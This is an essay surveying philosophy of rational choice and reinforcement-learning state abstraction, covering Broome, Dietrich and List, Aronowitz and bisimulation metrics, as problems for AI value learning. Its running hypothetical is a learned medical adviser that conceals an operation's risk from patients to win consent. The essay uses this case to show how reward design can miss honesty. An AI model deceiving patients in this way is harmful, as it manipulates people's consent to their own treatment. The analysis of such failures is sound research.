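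Maurice can say that three outcomes include everything he cares about, in which case his preferences are irrational, or that four do, in which case they are rational. He cannot say both, and decision theory cannot determine which is true. Mamou therefore rejects Broome's claim that moderate Humeans must oppose limits on redescription. Their view concerns preferences over outcomes that are already described, and it leaves open how to describe them. Mamou calls for a separate theory of representation to settle that, but does not supply one.

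The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred a programme that would save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when the same programmes were described by the number who would die, most people preferred the gamble. We call this inconsistent because we assume that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome. A learner that treated outcomes as different whenever they were worded differently would see no inconsistency, and would conclude that people value the two results differently.

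Mamou also considers whether Jeffrey's theory removes the problem, since it gives the same answer however finely we divide a proposition. Suppose Maurice values staying at home at 10 if it isn't cowardly and 4 if it is, Rome at 8, and mountaineering at 6. If the two cases are equally likely, "home" is worth 7 and his preferences no longer form a cycle. But Maurice always knows which trip he is turning down, so he never evaluates "home" on its own. He values it at 10 when the alternative is Rome and at 4 when it is mountaineering. Mamou thinks a person who interprets an offer this way may have misunderstood the words but is not irrational, and we still need to know which features to include.

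Filipović objects that Mamou's assumption excludes almost nothing. Herb would say that the pairing of shares is relevant to him, so his description would have four outcomes and no cycle. If people's own interests decide both what counts as an outcome and how outcomes rank, the two decisions will nearly always agree. If something else decides what counts as an outcome, we need a theory of which interests are legitimate, as Broome said. Mamou concedes that a Humean might still lose the argument at the earlier stage of deciding what counts as an outcome.

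Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that Mamou's solution conflicts with a popular argument for transitivity that involves swapping tickets at a loss. Redescription makes Maurice's preferences transitive, but a trader who deals only in tickets can still take his money. Broome calls this unfair, as if the trader had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. Humeans must therefore accept Broome's conclusion or give up one of their main reasons for demanding consistency.

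### Too fine or too coarse

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak presents a dilemma for anyone who hopes to fit people's choices to expected utility theory by redescribing outcomes. If outcomes are described as finely as possible, and nothing outside the theory limits their utilities, the choices fit many different utility functions and any probabilities. Suppose a doctor tells patients about a risk instead of concealing it. We can assign a utility of 1 to every result of telling and 0 to every result of concealing. Telling then has the higher expected utility, whatever the chance that patients agree, so we can't infer from the choice whether the doctor thinks concealment works.

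If outcomes are too coarse, no utilities fit at all. Buchak's example is Rhoda, who gives extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Suppose a gamble pays 3, 5 or 6 units of utility with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4.8. Rhoda is sure of getting at least 3, has a 0.7 chance of getting 2 more, and has a 0.4 chance of getting 1 more on top of that. She squares these chances, so the gamble is worth

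3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14

No assignment of utilities to the plain results represents all of Rhoda's preferences as maximizing expected utility. We could instead label each result with the gamble it came from and adjust its utility to match its contribution to her total. The three results then get utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their expected utility is 4.14, as required.

Buchak originally argued that this method breaks down when two results have equal utility, because their adjusted utilities depend on which we list first. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew solved that problem by pooling results of equal utility. Buchak accepts the solution but points out that the best result in the gamble then has the lowest adjusted utility, although Rhoda would rather have 6 for certain than 3. The order can also change when Rhoda's preferences don't. If we subtract 5 from all the original utilities,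 her preferences stay the same, but the adjusted utilities become −3.4, 0 and 0.4, and the best result has the highest. A learner could not tell from these numbers which result Rhoda likes best.

The danger is greatest for labels that occur in only one choice, but "after concealment" can occur in many. The doctor may also have preferences between a concealment that works 90 percent of the time and one that works 99 percent of the time, or between concealing a small risk and concealing a large one. The same few utilities then have to fit all of these preferences. Giving every result of concealment a utility of 0 would fail if the doctor preferred one concealment to another.

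### The rules as instructions to a learner

These rules come from a debate about when to split one outcome into several. Baccelli and Mongin observe that nobody in that debate seems to have considered redescriptions that merge outcomes. A value learner also has to merge outcomes, or nothing it learns about one patient will apply to the next.

To follow the justifier rule, a learner needs judgements about which differences would make a preference reasonable. It could ask people for them, or its designers could supply a list. The list would probably include honesty but not the tiredness of reviewers on Friday afternoons, so the medical adviser would treat disclosed and concealed operations as different outcomes and ignore when the reviewers gave their verdicts. But a justifier permits a preference and does not require one, so the adviser could still value concealed operations highly enough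 to keep concealing.

Required indifference instead needs a list of differences that ought not to matter, such as patients' surnames. If both lists were complete, the two rules would give the same answers, but real lists have gaps. If the designers leave honesty off the list of justifiers, the adviser treats honest and dishonest operations as the same outcome and goes on concealing. If they leave surnames off the list of irrelevant differences, the adviser keeps some outcomes apart unnecessarily and learns more slowly. Slow learning is probably less harmful here, although with enough gaps in that list the adviser would learn almost nothing.

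Dreier's rule requires comparisons between histories, which are easier to get for the adviser than for Maurice. Whether an operation followed concealment is a fact about its past and doesn't depend on what other options are available. Filipović makes a similar point with Dreier's example that $100 you stole is a different thing from $100 someone gave you. So reviewers can compare records of the same operation after disclosure and after concealment. A learner can also ask them whether the day they gave a verdict matters. They would presumably say no, which suggests that the Friday effect is a mistake rather than something they value.

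Patients' own choices are much weaker evidence. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz knows of no good way to infer people's true values from their choices if they might care about the context of the choice. Following Daniel Hausman, he adds that people can also be wrong about what their options are. A patient who agrees to an operation without knowing the risk is wrong in this way, so her agreement doesn't show that she is indifferent to concealment. The learner also can't query reviewers about every pair of histories. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish about a million histories, which make some 550 billion pairs, so the learner must already treat disclosure as possibly relevant before it queries reviewers about it.

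If a feature that matters in one place matters everywhere, Pettit's rule would need only twenty questions, one for each feature. A single answer about disclosure would then cover both Mrs Smith's operation and Mr Jones's, and would apply to patients who refused as well as those who agreed. The answer still depends on how the learner describes the feature. If the learner asks only whether people want advisers to mention risks, it will treat a mention on page thirty of a leaflet as honest.

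## Separating which properties matter from how they matter

Pettit's rule divides outcomes by the properties people want or want to avoid, but it doesn't explain how several properties combine into one verdict. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) represents a moral theory as a list of the properties that matter in each situation and a ranking of bundles of those properties. In the notation used earlier, U(h) = u(f(h)), the list corresponds to f and the ranking to u.

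### The two parts of a moral theory

The representation starts with verdicts. A context is a situation in which someone has to choose, and each context K makes some options available. A rightness function R gives the set R(K) of options that are permissible in K. It records what a theory permits but not why, so Dietrich and List add two things to explain the verdicts:

- The relevance function N gives the set N(K) of properties that matter in context K. It may vary between contexts, but only if the contexts themselves differ in some property that could account for the change.
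- The weighing relation ≽ compares bundles of properties. S ≽ T means that bundle S weighs at least as much as bundle T.

To judge an option x, we list its properties in context K and cross out those that are not in N(K). Call the remaining bundle N(x, K). The option is permissible if its bundle weighs at least as much as the bundle of every available option:

R(K) = {x available in K : N(x, K) ≽ N(y, K) for every y available in K}

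For a utilitarian, the only relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and more welfare outweighs less. A strict theory of rights could instead treat the rights that an option violates as its relevant properties, and hold that only the empty bundle, which contains no violations, outweighs any other. If every available option violates a right, this theory permits none of them.

Separating which properties matter from how they matter makes a value learner's search much smaller. If there are five yes-or-no features and the same ones matter in every context, the learner has only 32 sets of relevant features to consider, instead of more than 10^26 ways to partition histories into outcomes. Each set yields one partition, in which two histories are the same outcome if they agree on every relevant feature.

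However, the search may now miss the right partition. The medical adviser's histories differ in two features, disclosure and agreement. Choosing which of these features matter gives only four of the 15 possible partitions, and none of the four splits the operations by concealment while merging the refusals. To get that partition, the learner has to add "operation after concealment" to its list as a separate property.

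### Three pieces of cake, then two

Sen's polite guest may take any piece of cake except the largest, and no ranking of the pieces can reproduce the guest's choices. From a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one, so a ranking would have to rank those two equally. If somebody else takes the big piece first, the medium piece becomes the largest and the guest may take only the small one. The ranking would then have to put the small piece above the medium one, which contradicts ranking them equally.

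Dietrich and List represent the guest's norm with the property "polite", which a piece has if it is not the largest available. It can be the only relevant property, with {polite} outweighing the empty bundle and tying with itself:

| Pieces available | Piece | Relevant properties | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big, medium, small | Big | None | No |
| Big, medium, small | Medium | Polite | Yes |
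| Big, medium, small | Small | Polite | Yes |
| Medium, small | Medium | None | No |
| Medium, small | Small | Polite | Yes |

Once the biggest piece is gone, taking the medium piece is no longer polite, even though the relevance function and the weighing relation haven't changed. An observer who had never heard of table manners would find this guest's choices erratic. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

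### Where manipulation belongs

Politeness depends on the piece of cake and on what else is available. Dietrich and List distinguish three kinds of property:

- An option has an option property in every context. A vegetarian meal is vegetarian on any menu.
- A context property belongs to the situation, and so to every option in it. An example is that the menu offers more than one meal.
- A relational property depends on both. A meal can be the most calorific on one menu but not on another.

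Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, apply the same mathematics to the way people actually choose. One of their examples is a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and the president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they haven't. The reform and its consequences are the same in both cases, so no ranking of "reform" and "no reform" fits both votes. We can fit them with two relevant properties, "brings in the reform" and "rewards a breach of procedure". Voting for the reform has the second property only if there was a breach. The professor's weighing relation is then

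{reform} > no relevant properties > {reform, rewards a breach}

The breach itself is a context property because it has already happened and so is present whichever way the professor votes on the reform. If the professor gives each property a fixed weight and adds up the weights, listing the breach adds the same amount to both sides and doesn't affect the vote. The breach can change the vote only by changing the weight of another property, which moral holists think is possible.

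The property "was obtained by manipulation" can belong to the option or to the context, depending on who is choosing. Dietrich and List suggest that an option should include everything that counts as a consequence of choosing it, and the context only the situation in which the choice takes place. The medical adviser chooses whether to conceal the risk, so manipulation is part of its option. Manipulation is then an option property if silence about a risk always counts as concealment, but a relational property if silence is harmless when the patient has already read about the risk elsewhere.

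Suppose a surgeon receives the patient's signed consent a week later. The adviser concealed the risk whether or not the surgeon operates, so the concealment is a context property. Acting on consent obtained by manipulation is a relational property, like rewarding a breach, and the surgeon can still avoid it.

A learner can get this wrong even if its data are perfect. Suppose it advises the surgeon, describes the options as "operation" and "no operation", treats the adviser's conduct as part of the context, and scores each option by adding up fixed weights. The concealment then applies equally to both options, so changing the weight on honesty won't change the advice. A learner that considers only option properties would leave the concealment out. Dietrich and List define consequentialist theories as those that consider only option properties, but a consequentialist could still take manipulation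 into account by describing the options more fully.

### When a representation exists

Some sets of verdicts don't fit this scheme. Whether they do depends on a set P of admissible properties, which are the ones that might turn out to matter. Dietrich and List say that one bundle of admissible properties is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of another if there is a context where an option with the first bundle is right and an option with the second is available. They prove that verdicts have a representation if and only if they satisfy the following condition in every context:

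If an option's bundle is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of each available option's bundle, then that option is right.

Suppose the only admissible properties of a piece of cake are the three sizes. The medium piece is right when all three pieces are available, so the bundle {medium} is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of {small}, and of {medium} itself. The condition then requires the medium piece to be right when only the small and medium pieces are available. It isn't, so sizes alone can't represent politeness. If we also admit the property "polite", the medium piece has the bundle {medium, polite} in the first context and {medium} in the second. Then no piece with the bundle {medium} is ever right, so the verdicts satisfy the condition.

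So two options with the same admissible properties in the same context must be both right or both wrong. This gives the learner a way to notice that P is too small. If reviewers approve of one way of handling a consultation and condemn another with the same admissible properties, either P leaves something out or the reviewers have made a mistake.

The condition is easier to satisfy if P is larger. If P includes every property of the form "being option x in context K", any verdicts satisfy it, because no bundle occurs twice. This is the same as labelling every option with its menu, and Dietrich and List reject such representations as gerrymandered.

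Dietrich and List compare the choice of P to the background assumptions scientists need to test a theory. When Mercury's orbit didn't match Newton's theory, Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by proposing an extra planet, Vulcan. A learner that adds a property whenever it fails to predict a verdict could save any theory of human values in the same way.

So someone has to choose P in advance. Dietrich and List would leave out properties that could not plausibly matter to anyone, such as whether a yoghurt's label has an odd number of letters. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, similarly argue that any sensible account of a moral choice has to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. If you are deciding whether to donate to Doctors Without Borders, it matters that people are dying, but not that the doctors are 179 cm tall on average. These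 cases are easy because we already know which properties matter. It is harder to say whether P should include the fact that a patient later found out about the risk.

### Different properties, same verdicts

Even if we fix P, the verdicts may not determine which properties matter. Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content, where a theory's deontic content is its verdicts about what is permissible. According to ethical egoism, for example, everyone should maximise their own welfare. We could say that different properties matter depending on who is choosing, with Ann's welfare mattering when Ann chooses and Bob's when Bob chooses. Or we could say that the same property, the chooser's own welfare, always matters. Both descriptions give the same verdicts in every context.

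In another example, Alf is the parent of Alfie, and Bert is the parent of Bertie. A moral theory tells each parent to promote the welfare of both children but to count their own child's welfare twice. Suppose that one option gives Alfie 4 units of welfare and Bertie 1, and another gives Alfie 2 and Bertie 4. Alf's totals are 9 and 8, so he should choose the first option. Bert's totals are 6 and 10, so he should choose the second. Dietrich and List represent this theory in three ways:

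| What matters | How it matters |
|---|---|
| Alfie's welfare and Bertie's welfare | The weights depend on who is choosing |
| Alfie's welfare, Bertie's welfare and who is choosing | One weighing relation covers bundles that include Alf and bundles that include Bert |
| The welfare of the chooser's child and of the other child | The chooser's child counts twice |

All three representations agree on any choice Alf or Bert could face. But suppose another parent, Carla, has to choose between her own child's welfare and another child's. Only the third representation determines what she should do. A learner that had seen only Alf's and Bert's choices would have no evidence for preferring that representation.

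Dreier thinks little is at stake between theories that agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about moral reasons should disagree. Differences between theories matter for a value learner for a more practical reason. It observes only some verdicts, and theories that agree on those may disagree about the rest.

Knoks and Slavkovik describe a donor who gives to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donor does the right thing but has not responded properly to the situation. They also point out that the moral behaviour of agents trained on human feedback does not carry over to new environments, and that these agents can't justify a decision beyond reporting that "it maximized the reward". These two problems seem connected to me, because a reward is a single number that combines which properties matter with how much they matter, so it doesn't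 show which property produced it.

### The colour of the cup

Schwarz gives a simple example of the problem in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A theory that says only the colour of the cup matters predicts your preference just as well. We can't easily exclude colour from P either, since people sometimes care about it.

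According to Schwarz, Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property relevant. They could define the relevant properties as the person's reasons for the preference, so that taste, for example, counts and colour doesn't. But then their theory couldn't also explain what reasons are. A value learner would have to identify people's reasons before it could apply the definition.

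Asking people for their reasons helps only up to a point, because a reason can be either something a person values or a fact that makes an action a good way to get it. If we ask someone why they are carrying an umbrella, they will say that it's raining. The rain makes an umbrella a good way to stay warm and dry, which is what they value. Schwarz thinks that Dietrich and List's theory covers only reasons like warmth, which belong to a person's basic values.

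Reviewers of medical records may well object to the absence of something that matters only because of what it usually does. For example, a reviewer might object to a consultation because the patient never received a leaflet, when the leaflet matters only because it normally tells patients about the risk. If the learner adds leaflets to its list of relevant properties, it will approve of an adviser that hands out a leaflet that doesn't mention the risk.

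### How far new contexts help

The obvious reply to Schwarz is to swap the cups. If you still choose coffee when it comes in a blue cup and the tea comes in a red one, colour can't be all that matters to you. Dietrich and List develop this idea into a theory of prediction. A ranking of options is no help with an option it doesn't include, but familiar properties can occur in new combinations. They describe three ways to predict a choice in a new context:

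- Cautious prediction requires the new context to offer exactly the same bundles of admissible properties as a context we have already observed.
- Semi-courageous prediction requires only the bundles of relevant properties to match, though the new context must still have the same context properties as an observed one.
- Courageous prediction also ignores context properties that make no difference to what matters, which might include background music.

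If we have never seen the cups swapped, cautious prediction gives no answer. Semi-courageous prediction gives coffee if our theory is that taste matters, and tea if our theory is that colour matters. We can then find out which theory is wrong by watching a single choice.

Dietrich and List prove that cautious predictions are accurate if some representation fits all of the person's choices, including those we haven't observed. Semi-courageous predictions are accurate if the representation we fitted to the observed choices can be extended to all the others. Courageous predictions also require that no further context properties affect what matters. These results establish that the right theory will predict correctly, but they don't help us identify it. If we think that colour matters, for example, our predictions are guaranteed to be accurate only if colour does explain the person's choices.

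Dietrich and List expect a theory that fits by coincidence to fail eventually in new contexts, and they recommend observing a large and representative mix of contexts. This is good advice if the mix includes some cases like the swapped cups. But records from clinics where doctors always disclose the risk contain no such case, however many records there are. And if every dishonest consultation in a learner's records also lacks a signed form, the learner can't tell whether honesty or the form matters.

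Dietrich and List also propose a more direct test: add or remove one property in one of two bundles and see whether the choice changes. If you switch to tea when the coffee loses its taste, taste matters to you. If you still choose coffee when it comes in a plain cup, we have no evidence that the cup's colour matters to you. The test needs a wide range of contexts, including some where one property disappears and the others remain. Dietrich and List accept that such contexts don't always exist. For example, an adviser that stops concealing a risk also changes what the patient believes.

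Dietrich and List describe a man called Chocoholic Coco. If a basket contains a chocolate-covered fruit, he picks one of the largest fruits. Otherwise he doesn't mind which fruit he gets. Perhaps the smell of chocolate makes him start caring about size. Or perhaps size and the presence of chocolate are always relevant to him, and his weighing relation ranks fruits by size only when chocolate is present. No choice of fruit could decide between these two explanations. Dietrich and List prove that any representation whose relevant properties vary between contexts has an equivalent whose relevant properties stay the same.

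One proposal for choosing between such rivals is to prefer short, stable lists of properties and to use other evidence, such as what people say about their choices. Preferring short lists doesn't help in the coffee example, since taste and colour are one property each.

A wrong theory is more dangerous if a machine acts on it. Suppose a learner has wrongly inferred that you care only about red cups. If it only predicts your orders, it will make mistakes when the café happens to swap the cups, but if it serves your drinks, it will create that situation itself by giving you tea in a red cup whenever tea is cheaper.

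### Values in the way people divide possibilities

So far the learner has had to infer from people's verdicts and choices which properties matter. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way people divide up possibilities when they plan is part of what they value.

Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, and her conscious thoughts and feelings are secular. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still divides days at sunset instead of midnight. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former way of life. It could also be that her values have changed and her old categories are left over.

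The argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives at a particular time. To learn from it and plan ahead, the agent needs a state space, which divides the world into states and its possible actions into options. Agents with the same rewards may behave differently if they have different state spaces. Suppose Masha can choose from four dishes, with these rewards:

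| | Spicy | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 9 | 3 |
| Dairy | 8 | 6 |

She first picks the category with the higher average reward, then the best dish in it. If she chooses between meat and dairy, the averages are 6 and 7, so she eats the spicy dairy dish. If she chooses between spicy and mild, the averages are 8.5 and 4.5, so she eats the spicy meat dish. A learner that sees her eat the dairy dish and assumes she always picks what she likes best will get her rewards wrong. If the learner could read her rewards directly but still made that assumption, it would wrongly predict that she eats the spicy meat dish.

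For some machines, the state space merely reflects the rewards. Aronowitz imagines designing machines to work in hedge mazes. A machine that trims the hedges has to represent their height, one that clears the paths has to represent the weight of obstacles, and one that only has to find its way out needs just a floor plan. The designer decides on the rewards first, then picks the state space that gives the best results after accounting for the resources needed to use it. We could guess each machine's job from its state space, but we could already learn everything about what it values from its rewards.

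People's state spaces have other sources too, such as language. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Personal history is probably another source, though Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's past values shape their present categories. Revising all our categories whenever our values change would take a lot of effort, so it may be sensible to keep old ones. Aronowitz concludes that state spaces contain information about values that current rewards do not, and that the best explanation for this is that state spaces are part of valuing.

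I find the premise more convincing than the conclusion. The experiment suggests that language affects how people divide events, but nobody would infer from this that French speakers value changes of direction. Masha's question about lunch could be a similar habit.

Aronowitz also argues from what each view implies about changing one's mind. Hamza always picks the option he thinks will help birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single glazing with double glazing, although he knows the coating matters more to birds. If values are only rewards, Hamza cares fully about birds and has framed his decision badly. Aronowitz thinks that if Hamza keeps overlooking what matters to birds, he is ambivalent about them.

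In one example, Zaid doesn't care about birds at first, but picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. If values are only rewards, the habit is a mistake. Aronowitz thinks the habit gives Zaid a reason to start caring about birds. She isn't sure this verdict is intuitive, but her view allows people to improve their values by learning about the world.

Aronowitz says the argument doesn't apply to ideal agents, because state spaces matter to valuing only when an agent's capacity to compute is limited. The argument might therefore not apply to a very powerful learner, but it still applies to the people the learner learns from.

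A learner that infers values only from rewards would conclude that Masha doesn't care whether she mixes meat and dairy. It would treat her question about lunch as a planning error, and might encourage her to ask one that leads to more reward. Aronowitz thinks Masha could reasonably resolve her ambivalence in either direction, so the learner would be making that decision for her.

The medical adviser's learner could miss honesty in the same way if its reward is patients' satisfaction after their operations. Patients who never discover that the adviser concealed a risk may be just as satisfied as those who knew about it, so the learner won't learn from its rewards that disclosure matters. Patients often ask before an operation whether there is anything they haven't been told, which might be better evidence that it does.

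The learner shouldn't simply adopt people's own divisions either. Aronowitz also discusses the philosopher Charles Mills's account of white ignorance, in which white people neglect other people's situation partly by not paying attention to certain events and questions. A learner that copied their state spaces would ignore the same things.

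## Merging states that make no difference to reward

A learner could build its own state space from a reward, instead of copying people's, by merging states whenever keeping them apart wouldn't help it earn more. Aronowitz's designer of hedge-maze machines chose state spaces in roughly this way. A state abstraction makes the idea exact. It is a map φ that puts each state of a decision problem into one of a smaller number of classes, much as f puts histories into outcomes.

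Researchers in reinforcement learning usually model a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The value V*(s) of a state s is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible.

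### Five kinds of abstraction

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the existing methods into five types by what merged states must have in common. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the definitions, which run from strictest to loosest:

| Merged states must share | What the abstraction preserves |
|---|---|
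| Rewards, and the probability of reaching each class, for every action | A small model of the whole problem |
| The value of every action under every policy | How good any policy is |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | How good each action is at best |
| The best action and its value | The best policy, though some learning methods may never settle |
| The best action | Sometimes not even the best policy |

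An abstraction that meets one of these conditions meets all the conditions below it, so the lower rows allow more merging.

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe an agent that moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter. The third type of abstraction keeps the agent's two coordinates and the colour, so if the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, it reduces their 10,000 combinations to 100. The fourth keeps only the coordinates. The fifth keeps only one coordinate, and an agent that plans with it finds a worse policy. States with the same best action can differ in value, so a planner that knows only a state's class can't tell which states are worth reaching.

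The looser types also retain less information about the reward. If concealing a risk is never worse than disclosing it, the fifth type can merge every state the medical adviser meets, because the adviser only needs the rule "conceal". *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) uses another loose standard, under which an abstraction is sufficient if a given language-model agent still performs well with it.

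### Bisimulation, by repeated splitting

The strictest of the five types is called bisimulation. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the two definitions match. States s and t may share a class only if, for every action a and every class C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

Here P(C | s, a) is the total probability of landing in C. The name comes from the idea that bisimilar processes can simulate each other, according to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026). Giving every state its own class always satisfies the definition, so the interesting partition is the coarsest one that satisfies it.

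The definition looks circular, since we need the classes to check the classes. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that avoids the difficulty by starting too coarse:

1. Put all the states in one class.
2. Split any class whose members differ in reward for some action.
3. Split any class whose members differ in their probability of reaching some class.
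4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

To apply this to the medical adviser, suppose a case has eight states. At the start, the adviser either tells the patient about the risk or conceals it, and its actions have no effect after that. The patient takes time to decide, then has the operation with probability 0.6 if told and 0.9 if not. Then the case closes. The reward is 10 for an operation, 4 for no operation and 0 in every other state.

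| Step | Classes |
|---|---|
| All together | All eight states |
| Split by reward | Both operations; both refusals; start, told, not told and closed |
| First split by probability | Both operations; both refusals; told; not told; start and closed |
| Second split by probability | Both operations; both refusals; told; not told; start; closed |

The first split by probability separates "told" from "not told" because they lead to operations at different rates. The second separates "start" from "closed" because only the start leads to those two states. Another round changes nothing, which leaves six classes.

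Although this reward doesn't depend on honesty, the partition still separates patients who know about the risk from patients who don't while they are deciding, because predicting who will agree requires that distinction. Once they have decided, the partition merges operations where the adviser disclosed the risk with operations where it concealed the risk. The adviser therefore keeps track of its concealment only while the concealment can still lead to an operation.

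If a concealed operation earns 5 instead of 10, the first split separates the two operations and the algorithm finishes with seven classes. If a concealed refusal also earns less than an honest one, all eight states stay separate.

### The state has to carry a record

The designers can give a concealed operation a lower reward only because the states record whether the adviser told the patient. If the hospital's system had a single state called "operation", they couldn't give honest operations 10 and dishonest ones 5. Bisimulation couldn't recover the difference, because it only groups the states it receives.

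Checking that the states are Markov would catch only half of this mistake. A single "deciding" state isn't Markov, since the chance that the patient agrees depends on what the adviser told her, so a careful designer would add a record of disclosure there. But a single "operation" state would pass the check, because nothing that happens later in the example depends on the disclosure. A designer who keeps only the information needed for prediction would therefore drop the record at the operation, where it is needed to calculate the reward.

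One standard repair, described in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, is to include the last few steps in the state. Here the record has to go back two steps from the operation, and much further if the surgeon receives the consent form a week later. Designers could instead penalize the adviser when it conceals the risk. Ignoring discounting, an immediate penalty of 4.5 has the same expected effect as subtracting 5 from the reward in the 90 percent of cases that end in an operation. But the penalty doesn't help if the learner is advising the surgeon, whose first choice comes after the concealment.

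The most thorough fix is to treat the whole history so far as the state. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that can't observe the state directly, so its version of bisimulation partitions histories. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) also notes that the usual definition assumes an agent that observes a Markov state.

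### Measuring how different two states are

Exact bisimulation is fragile. If patients agree 60 percent of the time after one leaflet and 61 percent after another, the two leaflets lead to different classes, even if the gap is only an error in the estimates. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T K(s, t, a) ]

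The weights c_R and c_T are positive numbers that add up to at most 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. K(s, t, a) is the smallest possible total when we turn the next-state probabilities of s into those of t, where moving probability p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to the total. To calculate d, we start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances converge. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

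The distance limits how far two states can differ in value. If c_T is at least γ, then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / c_R

We set γ = 0.9, c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9, and divide the adviser's rewards by 10 to fit the scale. An operation and a refusal are then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 apart, and the honest and dishonest operations are at distance zero. To get from "told" to "not told", we move a probability of 0.3 from refusal to operation, so those states are 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.0162 apart. Their values can therefore differ by at most 0.0162 / 0.1 = 0.162, or 1.62 on the original scale. The actual values, 6.84 and 8.46, differ by exactly 1.62.

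A learner can now merge states that are merely close. Closeness isn't transitive, which also caused the problem with waits of 10 days, 11 days and so on under Dreier's rule. Ferns and colleagues therefore pick a few seed states and group the states within a distance ε of each seed, putting each state in only one group. A state's value then differs from its group's value by at most 2ε / (c_R(1 − γ)), which is 200ε with the numbers above. To guarantee an error of no more than one point on the adviser's ten-point scale, ε has to be 0.0005 or less. Ferns and colleagues also prove tighter bounds using the average distances within each group.

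Exact splitting takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations for |A| actions and |S| states, and calculating the metric takes more. With a million states, |S|³ is 10^18. There are far more than a million possible camera images, so researchers who work with them train neural networks to approximate the answer.

### Tests with neural networks

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. A network encodes each camera image as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that the distance between two images' encodings matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted next states. A second network learns to act from the encodings.

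Zhang and colleagues first tried this on simulated robots. Against plain backgrounds, a rival that learns to reconstruct the images generally did best. When natural videos played behind the robots, Deep Bisimulation for Control did substantially better than methods based on reconstruction. They then had it drive a simulated car along a highway with 20 other vehicles, using five cameras on the roof. These are averages over 100 drives, after 100,000 training steps:

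| Method | Successful drives (100 m) | Average distance | Crash intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning directly from images | 12% | 123 m | 4,604 |
| DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and its own next encoding | 17% | 107 m | 1,958 |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control | 24% | 179 m | 2,673 |

Its final performance was 46.8 percent better than that of the next best method, over three training runs.

It drove furthest but crashed harder than DeepMDP, and the reward penalised crashes only lightly. The car earned one point per metre of progress and lost one point per 10,000 newton-seconds of collision impulse, which is about enough to stop a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 24 km/h. A crash like that cancels out one metre of progress. Since the encodings reflect differences in reward, they presumably register a crash mainly through the progress the car loses afterwards.

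The metric may have contributed little to these results. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods across 370 task configurations. DeepMDP, which doesn't learn a metric, was a strong competitor, and so was learning directly from observations. When only the metric shaped the encoder, the benefit was marginal. Much of the success of one leading method came from predicting its own next encoding and from rescaling the encodings.

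Freed and colleagues learn the classes directly, without a metric. Their system learns to predict the reward and its own next encoding from the current encoding. A second network predicts the same next encoding from the full history. If the second network does better, the encoding has lost something relevant, and training restores it. The system achieved the highest average return on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with strong visual distractions. Freed and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, including a perfect second network, training produces a bisimulation. But an encoding that keeps the entire history also passes the test, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the system discards distractions. The pressure to discard them comes from limiting how much information the encoding can hold.

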